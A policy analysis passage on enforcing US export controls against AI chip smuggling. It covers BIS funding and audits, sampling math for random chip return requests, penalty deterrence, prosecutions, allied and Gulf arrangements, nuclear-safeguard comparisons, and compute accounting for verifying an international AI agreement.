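Sending someone to prison requires the Justice Department to prosecute them. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026) describes BIS as responsible for both civil and criminal enforcement. BIS agents do investigate crimes, but federal prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. Arresting a suspect or searching a warehouse in Malaysia also depends on the Malaysian government.

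### Staff, budget and checks

The White House asked for $313 million for BIS for fiscal 2026, up 64% from $191 million the year before, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Congress granted $235 million. The White House has asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

Most of the new money would go to enforcement. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, testimony by the head of the agency, gives these figures for the enforcement unit:

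| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials stationed abroad | 25 | 65 |

BIS had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the unit's resources were "spread too thin" and that it should be "orders of magnitude larger". The budget request would slightly more than double its size.

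Congress has not yet granted any of this increase. The House Appropriations Committee approved its spending bill on May 13 by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill includes the full $450 million (*FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*). The Senate's draft would provide $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

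Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) explains that the government is running on a stopgap law that keeps spending near 2026 levels until December 11. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House budget office is preparing for another stopgap lasting until March 31. If Congress passes one without an exception for BIS, the agency will have to wait until spring to hire most of the new agents. Both committees proposed far more money than BIS has now, so a substantial increase seems likely eventually.

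In fiscal 2025, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, covering every kind of controlled goods. All but 54 took place after shipment. Officers stationed abroad made about 88% of the checks. If there were 12 such officers all year, each averaged about 135 checks, or between two and three a week.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covered checks in China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to 2024. BIS chose 642 shipments for a visit out of about 9.3 million exports, or roughly one in 14,600. Most exports to China are ordinary goods that nobody needs to inspect, so the low ratio is less worrying than how BIS handled the 642 checks. It left 99 open. Officers had never made 23 of those visits, and half of the other 76 checks had stayed open for more than a year. In 13 cases with bad results,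 analysts had not put the companies on the watch list. Managers learned of the overdue checks from the auditors, partly because the case system cannot send reminders.

The audit on Russia is more relevant to AI chips because it dealt largely with goods that might pass through third countries. Analysts were searching millions of shipping records by hand and copying the results into spreadsheets. One analyst reviewed transactions from the past 12 months, while another reviewed five years. Most of the analysts interviewed did not know about or use the agency's guide to choosing targets. Of 676 checks, 38 came back unfavorable and 94 unverified, so about one in five did not clear the buyer. In 15 of the 94 unverified cases, the company was never added to the watch list.

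More staff would help with the workload. Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS budget would mean more outreach, enforcement* (2025) quotes a former senior agent as saying that many agents might be handling 30 cases at once. But an analyst who doesn't know what to look for will miss a suspicious order even with a small caseload.

### Visits, video and returned chips

A visit abroad is expensive, so inspectors may want cheaper ways to confirm that a buyer still has its chips. Avellar and Grunewald compare visits with video and with random return requests, in which an owner must send particular chips to an American office at short notice. They do not put a price on each method, but the work involved gives a rough ranking:

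| Method | Main costs | Their rating | How a smuggler might cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Travel, and staff time on both sides | High | Replicas, swapped labels |
| Fixed cameras | Equipment, then little | Medium | Faked video |
| Guided video tour | An hour or two of staff time | Medium | Faked video, a staged room |
| Random return request | Courier, secure storage, a spare chip | High | Flying the chip back in time |

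On-site inspectors have to verify who is showing them around as well as inspect the machines. In the Supermicro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data center's law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that companies submit their representatives' names in advance so that inspectors can check credentials at the door.

Auditors can inspect a site by video instead of traveling to it. They can make the video harder to fake by giving unexpected instructions, such as asking a technician to hold up a code or open a certain rack. Fixed cameras can carry cryptographic certificates that identify them, and each can be placed in view of another so that anyone who tampers with one is recorded.

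Nuclear inspectors have used sealed cameras for years, but the International Atomic Energy Agency's earlier focus on inspecting particular facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. Similarly, a camera in a declared data center cannot film servers that went from the port to another warehouse.

The random return request is the least familiar method. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) proposed a registry that would allow random inspections or mail-ins, when they thought smugglers were moving only hundreds of chips a year. In the current version of the proposal, BIS would pick serial numbers from the registry and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a US embassy or trade office. Staff there would confirm that each chip is genuine and send it back. BIS could lend the owner a replacement during the check.

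Unlike location checks, return requests work on chips that are still in boxes. Megaspeed, for instance, would have had to open a box to answer one, and could not have just said that its servers were awaiting installation.

A smuggler who still controlled a diverted chip could meet the deadline. The flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours, so the smuggler could bring the chip back in hand luggage and give it to a courier in Singapore the next day. Avellar and Grunewald would require the chip to be sent through an established shipping company, but this would show only where it was posted, not where it was the day before. Cheating becomes much harder once the smuggler has sold the chips, because the new owner would have to help by taking a server apart, perhaps several times a year.

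### How many chips to ask for

Return requests are cheap enough to use on a random sample, and a small sample can reveal a large diversion. Suppose a share *f* of the chips on a list is missing. Each randomly chosen chip has a chance of 1 − *f* of being present. The chance that all *n* requested chips are present is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so

chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% are missing, 59 requests give

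1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

or a 95% chance. The table shows how many requests it takes to reach 95% for other shares.

| Share of chips missing | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of requests needed hardly depends on how many chips a large owner has. Fifty-nine requests work as well for an owner with 100,000 chips as for one with 10,000. At Megaspeed, Nvidia could not account for about 50,000 of 136,000 chips, or 37%. If all of those chips were missing, seven requests would have had a 96% chance of selecting at least one of them.

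Small owners are harder to sample. If a company had 100 chips and sold five, BIS would have to recall 45 of the 100 for a 95% chance of catching the sale, so it would do better to visit and count them all.

The formula assumes that the missing chips are on the list BIS samples from. If the owner writes that list, an owner who has resold 500 of 10,000 chips can list only the other 9,500, and no number of requests will find the missing 500. The list should therefore start from the chip maker's serial numbers and the sellers' delivery records. It also has to name the current owner, which is difficult after several resales abroad.

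BIS must also randomly choose which chips to inspect, so that the owner cannot predict which ones to keep. Its staff must be able to recognize a fake, preferably by testing the chip's cryptographic signature.

Finally, some chips are missing only because they broke and were thrown away. At the failure rate of 0.45% a year in the supercomputing study, an honest owner who threw away a year's dead chips without reporting them would have about a 23% chance of failing at least one of 59 requests. Owners would therefore need to report failures or keep the dead chips.

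### How large a penalty has to be

A smuggler who thinks only about money will go ahead if the expected gain is larger than the expected penalty. To deter him, the law needs

penalty × chance of having to pay it > gain

Take a batch of chips that costs $100 million and sells in China for 50% more. Ignoring expenses, the gain is $50 million. If there is a 25% chance that the authorities catch and penalize the smuggler, then

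penalty > $50 million ÷ 0.25 = $200 million

Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* gives the maximum civil penalty as twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 per violation, whichever is larger. For this batch the maximum is $200 million, but the penalty must exceed that amount. BIS might raise the maximum by valuing the transaction at the resale price of $150 million, or by charging several transfers separately.

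Because the maximum is twice the value of the goods, the size of the batch drops out of the calculation. The highest possible fine deters a smuggler only if the chance of paying it is greater than half the resale premium:

| Resale premium | Chance of a penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 100% | 50% |

A 25% chance of a penalty is probably too high. That figure matches Epoch AI's median guess for the share of smuggling that anyone detects, including reporters, and most of the schemes on Epoch AI's list have not led to a penalty. If only one in five detected schemes led to a penalty, the chance would fall to 5% and the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion.

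Delay weakens the threat of a fine further. If the smuggler can earn 10% a year on his money, a $200 million fine paid five years from now is equivalent to paying about $124 million today. A shell company with no money may never pay.

However, the calculation leaves out prison and seizure of the goods. The defendants in the Supermicro case face up to 20 years if convicted, and few people would treat a prison sentence as a business expense. If the goods were seized, this smuggler would lose the $100 million he spent.

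The same fine is a stronger threat to an ordinary seller. A server builder that earns 10% on the batch makes $10 million, so a 5% chance of a $200 million penalty would cancel the profit. That assumes BIS can show the seller broke the rules.

David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February 2026 that the current penalties were "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". He contrasted them with the law on military exports, which allows up to $1.2 million per violation. Matching that figure would matter most for small sales. The maximum for one server worth $268,000 would rise from $536,000 to $1.2 million. The maximum for the $100 million batch would stay at $200 million, twice its value, unless BIS counted each server as a separate violation.

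### Penalties so far

BIS reports that civil and criminal penalties in its cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Its civil penalties rose from $10 million to $108 million, but $95 million of that came from one company, Cadence Design Systems. Other civil penalties in 2025 totaled about $13 million.

Cadence, which makes chip design software, admitted that employees had transferred restricted technology to a Chinese university that the United States links to nuclear weapons research, according to Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*. In February 2026, BIS announced a larger penalty of $252 million against Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines. The company had shipped $126 million of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary, and the penalty was twice that value, the legal maximum. Kessler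 also mentions a $36 million settlement with Bosch over microelectronics and automotive software.

None of these cases concerned AI chips, but they show that BIS will impose the maximum penalty on a large American manufacturer, which has assets to seize and depends on its right to export. Server builders therefore have reason to worry. The cases are weaker evidence of what BIS can collect from a trading company in Kuala Lumpur.

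The criminal figures also cover more than AI chips. BIS investigations led to 65 convictions in fiscal 2025, including those of people who sent guns to Mexico, aircraft parts to Venezuela and stolen cars abroad.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). According to Peters, enforcement cost $87 million in fiscal 2025 and produced $192 million in penalties and more than $81 million in forfeitures. But a few big settlements account for much of that money, and another 290 agents would not necessarily produce another settlement as large as Cadence's. Revenue is also an odd measure of success, because enforcement that deterred smuggling would leave fewer people to fine.

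### Rewards for whistleblowers

A higher chance of detection deters smuggling just as a higher fine does, and it doesn't depend on how much the smuggler can pay. In the $100 million example, raising the chance from 25% to 50% would halve the necessary penalty. Paying insiders for information is one way to make detection more likely.

CNAS recommends copying the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, which pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties their information leads to. The commission had paid out more than $2.2 billion by 2024, which implies penalties of between $7 billion and $22 billion. In April 2025, senators from both parties introduced a bill to create a similar program for export controls.

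A $200 million penalty would bring a reward of $20 million to $60 million. That might have persuaded someone to come forward in almost any of the main cases, since a large diversion needs warehouse workers, accountants and drivers as well as organizers. Rewards could be especially useful for compliance staff whose doubts are ignored, as allegedly happened at Supermicro.

The reward comes out of a penalty, however, so there is little to share when the culprit is a shell company. A witness in China would also run serious risks, and a program that brought in thousands of tips would need staff to review them.

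CNAS proposes letting private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, as they already can in cases of fraud against the government. This would partly make up for the shortage of investigators, but it could also leave honest exporters defending themselves against weak claims from people hoping for a settlement.

### Recent prosecutions

Besides the Supermicro indictment, federal prosecutors have brought several smaller cases. Gerut describes one in which Janford Realtor, the supposed Florida real estate company, allegedly sent Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Prosecutors say 400 A100s got through. Law enforcement stopped two other shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s, and the government is seeking to keep the H200s.

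In March 2026, authorities arrested Stanley Yi Zheng, and Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English surrendered three days later. Prosecutors allege that the three tried to buy servers for China by inventing customers in Thailand. In October 2023, English allegedly placed a $170 million order for 750 servers, 600 of which contained chips that needed a license. One company's compliance checks stopped the order, and a later order for 500 servers also failed.

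When Kelly drafted a message to attract business partners, Zheng allegedly told him not to mention China, because it would draw the government's attention. According to the court records, he also thought nobody could use their conversation as evidence. If the account is accurate, the men knew they were taking a risk and thought it was small.

In one case, investigators prevented the diversion by intercepting goods in Florida. In the other, a seller prevented it by refusing the order about two and a half years before the arrests.

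### Is enforcement what chiefly matters?

Diversion is already illegal, and the people accused of it in the main cases allegedly forged leases, invented customers and staged inspections. Advocates of stronger enforcement argue that anyone willing to do this will also lie on a new form, so more investigators would hinder them more than new rules, which would mostly burden honest buyers. There is much truth in this, but some rules, such as the new license requirement for Malaysia, make lying easier to punish.

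A second premise is that smugglers weigh risk against profit. CNAS estimated that the smugglers in three reported cases probably made $140 million, more than BIS then spent on export enforcement in a year. Profits that large, along with few convictions, help explain why people keep trying. The premise fits commercial resellers better than buyers working for the Chinese military, who may value the chips far above their price and have a government's protection.

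Supporters of more enforcement funding must also show that it would make smugglers more likely to be caught. BIS wants an increase of $215 million for the whole agency, which is less than a tenth of what one company in Southeast Asia spent on Supermicro servers. A few more officers in Singapore and Kuala Lumpur could visit every large buyer in the region each year. This seems the most promising use of the money, because a handful of large schemes account for most of the alleged diversion.

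The last premise, that everything else depends on enforcement, shows that enforcement is necessary but not that it matters more than the measures that supply its leads. A failed location check or a seller's warning achieves little if nobody investigates. But investigators also depend on those warnings, because an analyst searching millions of shipping records by hand is unlikely to find what a distributor could have reported in one email.

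#### Limited jurisdiction

BIS can fine a foreign reseller but may not be able to collect, and it cannot enforce a fine against the buyers in Shenzhen at all. Prosecutors face a similar problem when a suspect is abroad, like Steven Chang in the Supermicro case. Other governments can prosecute people in their own countries, but the US government cannot order them to.

Supporters can answer that the largest alleged schemes started with established sellers, most of which are subject to American law, so BIS can stop the supply by making those sellers more careful. This argument is convincing for new servers bought in bulk, but not for chips that have already passed through three small traders abroad.

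#### Delay

Export cases generally take four to five years from opening to closing, according to the audit on Russia. BIS had closed only seven of the 290 cases it opened in the two years the auditors studied. The ordinary time limit for bringing a case is five years, so a violation that stays hidden for a year or two may be hard to punish. Peters has asked Congress to extend the limit to ten years, which would save some cases but not speed them up.

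Delay matters more for AI chips than for most goods. A developer who received smuggled H100s in 2023 could have trained several models on them before a case opened in 2024 ended. Punishment may still deter other smugglers who hear about it, but it cannot undo the training. Detentions and Entity List designations work faster if officials act on their suspicions, but they listed Megaspeed more than two years after first suspecting it.

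#### Staffing

BIS would need time to recruit and train 370 people, and earlier growth did not solve its problems. GAO found that the agency's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024 and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585, but BIS still had no long-term workforce plan.

Some of the failures the two audits found had little to do with staff numbers. Analysts lacked a common method, supervisors did not follow up bad results, and the computer system could not flag overdue checks. BIS accepted both recommendations in the China audit and plans to replace its outdated systems. Software that matched export filings against the watch list and alerted supervisors to late visits would probably do more in its first year than the same money spent on new agents who had to search by hand.

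## Cooperation and agreements between states

Malaysian police can search a warehouse in Johor, but American officials can enter it only with permission. Once a chip is abroad, the US government depends on other governments, and some people conclude that international agreements are the best way to prevent diversion. In this debate, "international agreement" can mean at least four different things:

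| Kind of agreement | Whom it binds | What anyone checks | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared control list, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement | Member governments, by political promise | Members report some sales and refusals to one another | Nothing automatic |
| Parallel controls by allies | Each ally's own companies | Each government checks its own exporters | Penalties under that country's law |
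| Conditions attached to chip sales, as in the Gulf | The buyers, and sometimes their government | Audits and visits, if the terms provide for them | The United States can cut off supply |
| A treaty that includes China | Every state that joins | Whatever the treaty lets inspectors see | Other members can protest, retaliate or withdraw |

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that has kept common lists of weapons, and of civilian goods with military uses, since 1996. Each member writes the lists into its own law and decides for itself whether to license a sale. Members tell one another about some approvals and refusals, but nobody inspects the goods after delivery, and if a member licenses a doubtful sale, the others can only complain.

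The Wassenaar Arrangement's members decide by consensus, and Russia is one of them, so it could block a common control on AI chips. BIS's computing thresholds are American rules, not Wassenaar ones. However, BIS does use Wassenaar membership in its foundry rules, under which a chip designer based in a member state can qualify as "authorized". BIS leaves Russia, Ukraine and Malta out of the country group it uses for this.

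Even with Russia's consent, a Wassenaar control would not bind most of the places that smugglers use. China, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates are not members. Some of these governments copy international lists into their own law, so a common control would have some effect there. But customs officers would still need another way to find out who had ordered a particular shipment of servers.

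### Allies' own controls and the Match Act

The United States imposed its 2022 controls unilaterally. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) predicted that their long-term effect would depend greatly on whether the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan adopted similar controls. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands began to require licenses to export some advanced chipmaking machines. Each government decides how strictly to enforce its own licenses.

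BIS can control finished AI chips without allied legislation, because the foreign direct product rule already covers Nvidia's chips. It needs allies more to control chipmaking machines, because ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan are among the few companies that build them. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, the Match Act would pressure allies to restrict the sale and maintenance of advanced chipmaking equipment destined for China. The act is one of the three measures that Tim Scott agreed to include in the December defense bill.

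Restricting maintenance could be effective because these machines need spare parts and visiting engineers, so an ally can still affect a machine that one of its companies sold years ago. A smuggled H100, by contrast, can run for years without any help from Nvidia. The bill's supporters hope to slow China's production of competing chips, but the bill would do nothing directly about smuggled servers. It could even make diversion harder to police, because governments whose companies lose business under American pressure may be less helpful when BIS asks about a shipment of servers.

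States have also made looser declarations that require little of them. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* names Singapore, Israel, Japan and the Netherlands among the participants in Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on economic security that the UAE joined in January 2026. Despite Singapore's participation, BIS named it in November as unusually prone to diversion.

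### Conditions attached to chip sales in the Gulf

A government that wants American chips may accept conditions that it would reject in a general treaty. In 2024 the Biden administration let Microsoft sell advanced AI technology to the UAE on strict terms, including that G42, the country's leading AI company, cut its ties to Chinese technology firms, according to CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*. The Trump administration agreed on a broader partnership with the UAE in May 2025. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, the UAE's ambassador promised regular audits, third-party checks and active oversight by both governments.

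BIS relaxed its licensing rules for the UAE in July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register, lets Emirati government agencies, two Emirati companies and certain American companies receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a license. Other buyers there still need one. Approved recipients must still follow BIS's rules on end uses and end users, so an approved company cannot rent unlimited computing power to a firm in Beijing.

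The two Emirati companies, G42 and its cloud division Core42, will lose their approval after April 6, 2027, unless they become American companies or BIS renews it. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export control experts had never seen such a clause and did not know how the companies could satisfy it. Incorporating in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake. The deadline gives BIS leverage because BIS can decline to renew the approval without proving that anyone diverted a chip.

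BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and G42 has offered to do some of the checking itself. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) quotes a State Department official who told Congress that G42 would use cryptographic tracking and verify its users. American officials could then see whether anyone was misusing its computing clusters. The official described the scheme as voluntary, so G42 could presumably change it. The United States would have a firmer basis for objecting to changes if BIS made the scheme a condition of renewal.

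Whether the United States would cut off a buyer depends on what else it wants from that country. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that the UAE gained its new access to chips after carrying out dozens of airstrikes against Iran. Sheikh Tahnoon, the Emirati official who controls G42, and other investors had also put $500 million into the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The White House denies any conflict of interest. But an administration that values an ally's bases and money might hesitate to punish it over a few thousand missing chips. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it is unclear what the United States got in return for relaxing the controls.

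Saudi Arabia has a similar arrangement. An opinion article in PubAffairs Bruxelles says the two Gulf states received permission to import hundreds of thousands of Blackwell chips a year on the assurance that they would not send them to China. Someone must count the chips afterward to verify that assurance. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* recommends formal oversight of the Gulf deals and a common framework to replace one-off deals. Common terms would also make it harder for a buyer to obtain weaker checks as a diplomatic favor.

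### What Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan have done

#### Singapore

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. But its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026 that it would act against companies that used Singapore to get around such controls, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Its prosecutors have relied on ordinary fraud law, which lets them prosecute lies told to companies such as Supermicro or Dell without enforcing American law. The charges against Li and the Aperia companies concern false statements to server builders about who would use the servers.

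Fraud law suits Singapore well because, as Wong noted, the vast majority of chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. According to 2025 figures in The Straits Times, Nvidia attributed 22% of its global chip revenue to Singapore, but buyers used only 1% of the chips there. Sellers bill a company in Singapore and ship the servers elsewhere. Singapore's customs officers cannot inspect those servers, but its police can question the company that signed the order. A buyer who tells the seller nothing false would be harder to prosecute for fraud.

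Singapore and the United States, though friendly, coordinated badly in the Megaspeed case. BIS opened its inquiry in 2024. Singapore began its own in February 2025 and realized only around June that BIS was also interested in the company, as Josephine Teo, its digital minister, explains in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. Singapore then asked the United States for help with Megaspeed's declarations about its servers, and later complained that it had received little. Teo acknowledged that law enforcement agencies often have reasons to withhold information. Singapore gave Alice Huang a stern warning for knowingly giving the police inaccurate information, and barred her from returning.

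#### Malaysia

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. According to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*, this effectively made Malaysia an extension of the American controls. But Malaysia requires no license to import the chips, so its officials can see only the shipments that are declared when they leave.

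"We do not even know who is importing these chips," trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told Parliament on December 1, 2026, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked the United States for a list of importers. With reliable import records, Malaysia could do a simple subtraction for each buyer:

chips to explain = chips imported − chips exported with a permit − chips still on site

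The other two numbers mean little without the first. The US government could supply much of the data for it from export filings and the licenses it now requires, though the filings may omit servers shipped directly from Taiwan. Sharing the list would cost far less than stationing another officer in Kuala Lumpur.

Malaysia also plans to make data centers disclose how many controlled chips they import and how much electricity they use. Inspectors could then compare the two figures. A data center that has imported 10,000 H100s should have 1,250 servers, which would draw about 13 megawatts. If it uses only 5 megawatts, inspectors should ask whether the other servers are idle, still in boxes or gone. The gap would give them a reason to investigate but would not prove diversion, since an honest operator may have installed only some of its servers.

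The disclosure rules are not yet law. The government expects to introduce a data center bill in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). An analyst quoted in the article says many operators have promised their clients confidentiality. Operators that rent out only space and power may not know who ultimately uses the machines.

#### Taiwan

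Taiwan matters as a producer because TSMC makes the chips and several Taiwanese companies build servers around them. In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, to its own list of restricted organizations, so Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply them. Taiwan's August 2026 case against nine people accused of illegally exporting AI servers to China goes further than Singapore's fraud cases because the alleged offense is the export itself. Taiwan has its own security reasons to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military, whereas Singapore and Malaysia mainly want to protect their reputations and their access to chips.

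### Consent to inspections, and why China need not help

Under international law, a state may not use police powers on another's territory without its consent, so BIS needed Singapore's cooperation to inspect Megaspeed in June 2025. A data center can admit American officials voluntarily, but if it refuses, only the host government can force it to let them in, seize its records or arrest its manager.

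BIS can put pressure on governments that refuse checks. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) explains that if a government persistently prevents checks, BIS can add the company it wanted to visit to the Entity List. The company then loses American supplies because of what its government did. This threat may work on a Chinese manufacturer that wants to keep buying American parts, but it has little effect on a trader in Shenzhen who deals only in smuggled chips.

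China has no general duty to help enforce American export rules, which it never agreed to. Reselling Nvidia chips breaks no Chinese law, so Chinese police have no crime to investigate unless someone has also evaded customs or committed fraud. Helping the Americans could also put a Chinese company at legal risk. In May 2025, after BIS warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips, China's Commerce Ministry replied that anyone who helped carry out the American measures might be breaking Chinese law, as SHINE's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'* reports. That warning did not concern smuggled Nvidia chips, but it might make a reseller reluctant to give BIS sales records.

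### How governments responded to the November 2026 licenses

China's Foreign Ministry called the new US rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States applies its own law to other countries' trade, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and argued that the rule broke understandings between the two presidents, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The two countries' trade truce expires in January 2027, which gives China an early opportunity to retaliate.

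The complaint about jurisdiction is partly justified. A Malaysian company can break American law by selling a Taiwanese-made server to another company in Kuala Lumpur, although neither company had any say in that law. But China has been inconsistent in making this complaint. In October 2025 it announced controls on rare earths that would have covered some foreign-made goods containing them, then suspended those controls a month later.

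Malaysia has objected much less. Johari treats compliance with the American rules as a condition of buying the chips. He also argues that the United States, as the producer, should vet buyers and tell Malaysia who they are, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. He had seen no documents showing that data center tenants had reexported chips, and said the government could not simply accuse them. Malaysia did promise to tell data centers not to serve companies that BIS had blacklisted.

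Singapore asked for "trusted access" for legitimate companies and agreed with Washington to work on practical arrangements. The exemption for American-owned companies is harder for Singapore to accept. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*, Ramkishen Rajan, a professor at the National University of Singapore, said that "two companies in the same building in Singapore could face quite different rules." BIS can defend the difference by arguing that an American parent company is easier to punish. But a local competitor such as Singtel, which says its AI service is for Singapore only, may reasonably suspect that the rule also protects American business.

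Brazil stands out among the five countries because the main known smuggling routes run through Asia. The Rio Times' *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (2026), published the day after BIS released the rule, included no statement from the Brazilian government.

All five governments have reason to be careful, because BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion. The United States could restrict imports from such a country, limit its access to other kinds of chips, or lower its standing in the American export system, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026). Cooperation under threat may still be useful, but a government that mainly wants to avoid punishment can satisfy the United States with a few visible prosecutions while learning little about where the chips go.

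### How far nuclear safeguards are a model

Supporters of a wider treaty often compare chips to nuclear material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors measure the material, compare the results with the state's records, and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits.

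The IAEA tries to detect quickly whether a "significant quantity" of nuclear material has gone missing. This is roughly the amount needed for one bomb, or 8 kg for plutonium. If a state cannot or will not resolve a discrepancy, the IAEA's board can report it to the United Nations Security Council. The IAEA cannot punish anyone itself, and the Security Council's permanent members can veto a response.

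Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and during the 1980s inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material it declared. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly developing ways to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha, a site the inspectors were visiting. The inspectors were verifying Iraq's declarations, which omitted the program, and the IAEA learned its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but each state chooses whether to accept it.

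A country's list of its AI chips could be more reliable than its nuclear declarations. Malaysia, for example, cannot make an H100, so inspectors could start from the serial numbers that Nvidia and its suppliers hold and ask where each chip went. This would not work as well for China, which has its own chip factories. A Chinese factory could leave part of its output out of the declared total, much as Iraq left its enrichment program out of its nuclear declarations.

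Chips are also easier to count than nuclear material in bulk. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1%, a loss of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, could go undetected in its records. The operator of a data center with 10,000 chips should be able to count them exactly, and a cryptographic signature can verify each chip's identity.

In other respects, nuclear inspectors have an easier job. Few places have a civilian reason to hold separated plutonium, so finding some in an ordinary warehouse is alarming in itself. But there are millions of AI chips, and thousands of businesses have good reasons to own them. A hospital and a weapons laboratory can use the same H100 chips, so inspectors who find one can't tell from the chip alone whether its owner is doing anything wrong.

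Nuclear safeguards also differ from American chip controls in what states get in return. States that accept safeguards can expect most other states to accept them as well, and the treaty promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology. The United States, by contrast, asks Malaysia to police private chip traders for the benefit of American security. Access to chips could serve as a similar reward, but the United States would have to offer it on terms that do not change with each administration.

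### Verifying an AI treaty by accounting for chips

A treaty that included China would probably not require it to enforce American export controls. The more common proposal is for the United States and China to both limit dangerous AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the two countries could check each other's compliance. It assumes that both governments strongly want an agreement but may still try to cheat.

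Inspectors would first have to locate the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest using visits, counts and security cameras, or chips that report their own location. They propose tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers, because chips come through a narrow supply chain and developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites. Preventing smuggling is therefore part of verification. Export controls that keep most chips in a few countries also help, because fewer governments then have to take part.

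The next step is to account for what the chips have been doing. Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations, and a declared data center has 10,000 H100s. In 30 days they provide

10,000 × 720 hours = 7.2 million chip-hours

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If a training run achieves 40% of that, each chip-hour yields

0.4 × 989 × 10¹² × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations

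The data center could therefore barely exceed the limit in a month. But if inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 95% of that month's chip-hours, the remaining 360,000 allow only about 5 × 10²³ operations, a twentieth of the limit. The operator would need to hide work at that rate for about 20 months to complete a forbidden run.

Confirming the 95% is the hard part. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work to check the results, but they would need a data center that both countries trusted with their secrets. Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting how fast data can pass between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. These chips could still answer users' questions, since text requires little data, but could not efficiently join a large training run. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged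 that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of development, though physical access could often substitute for missing technology.

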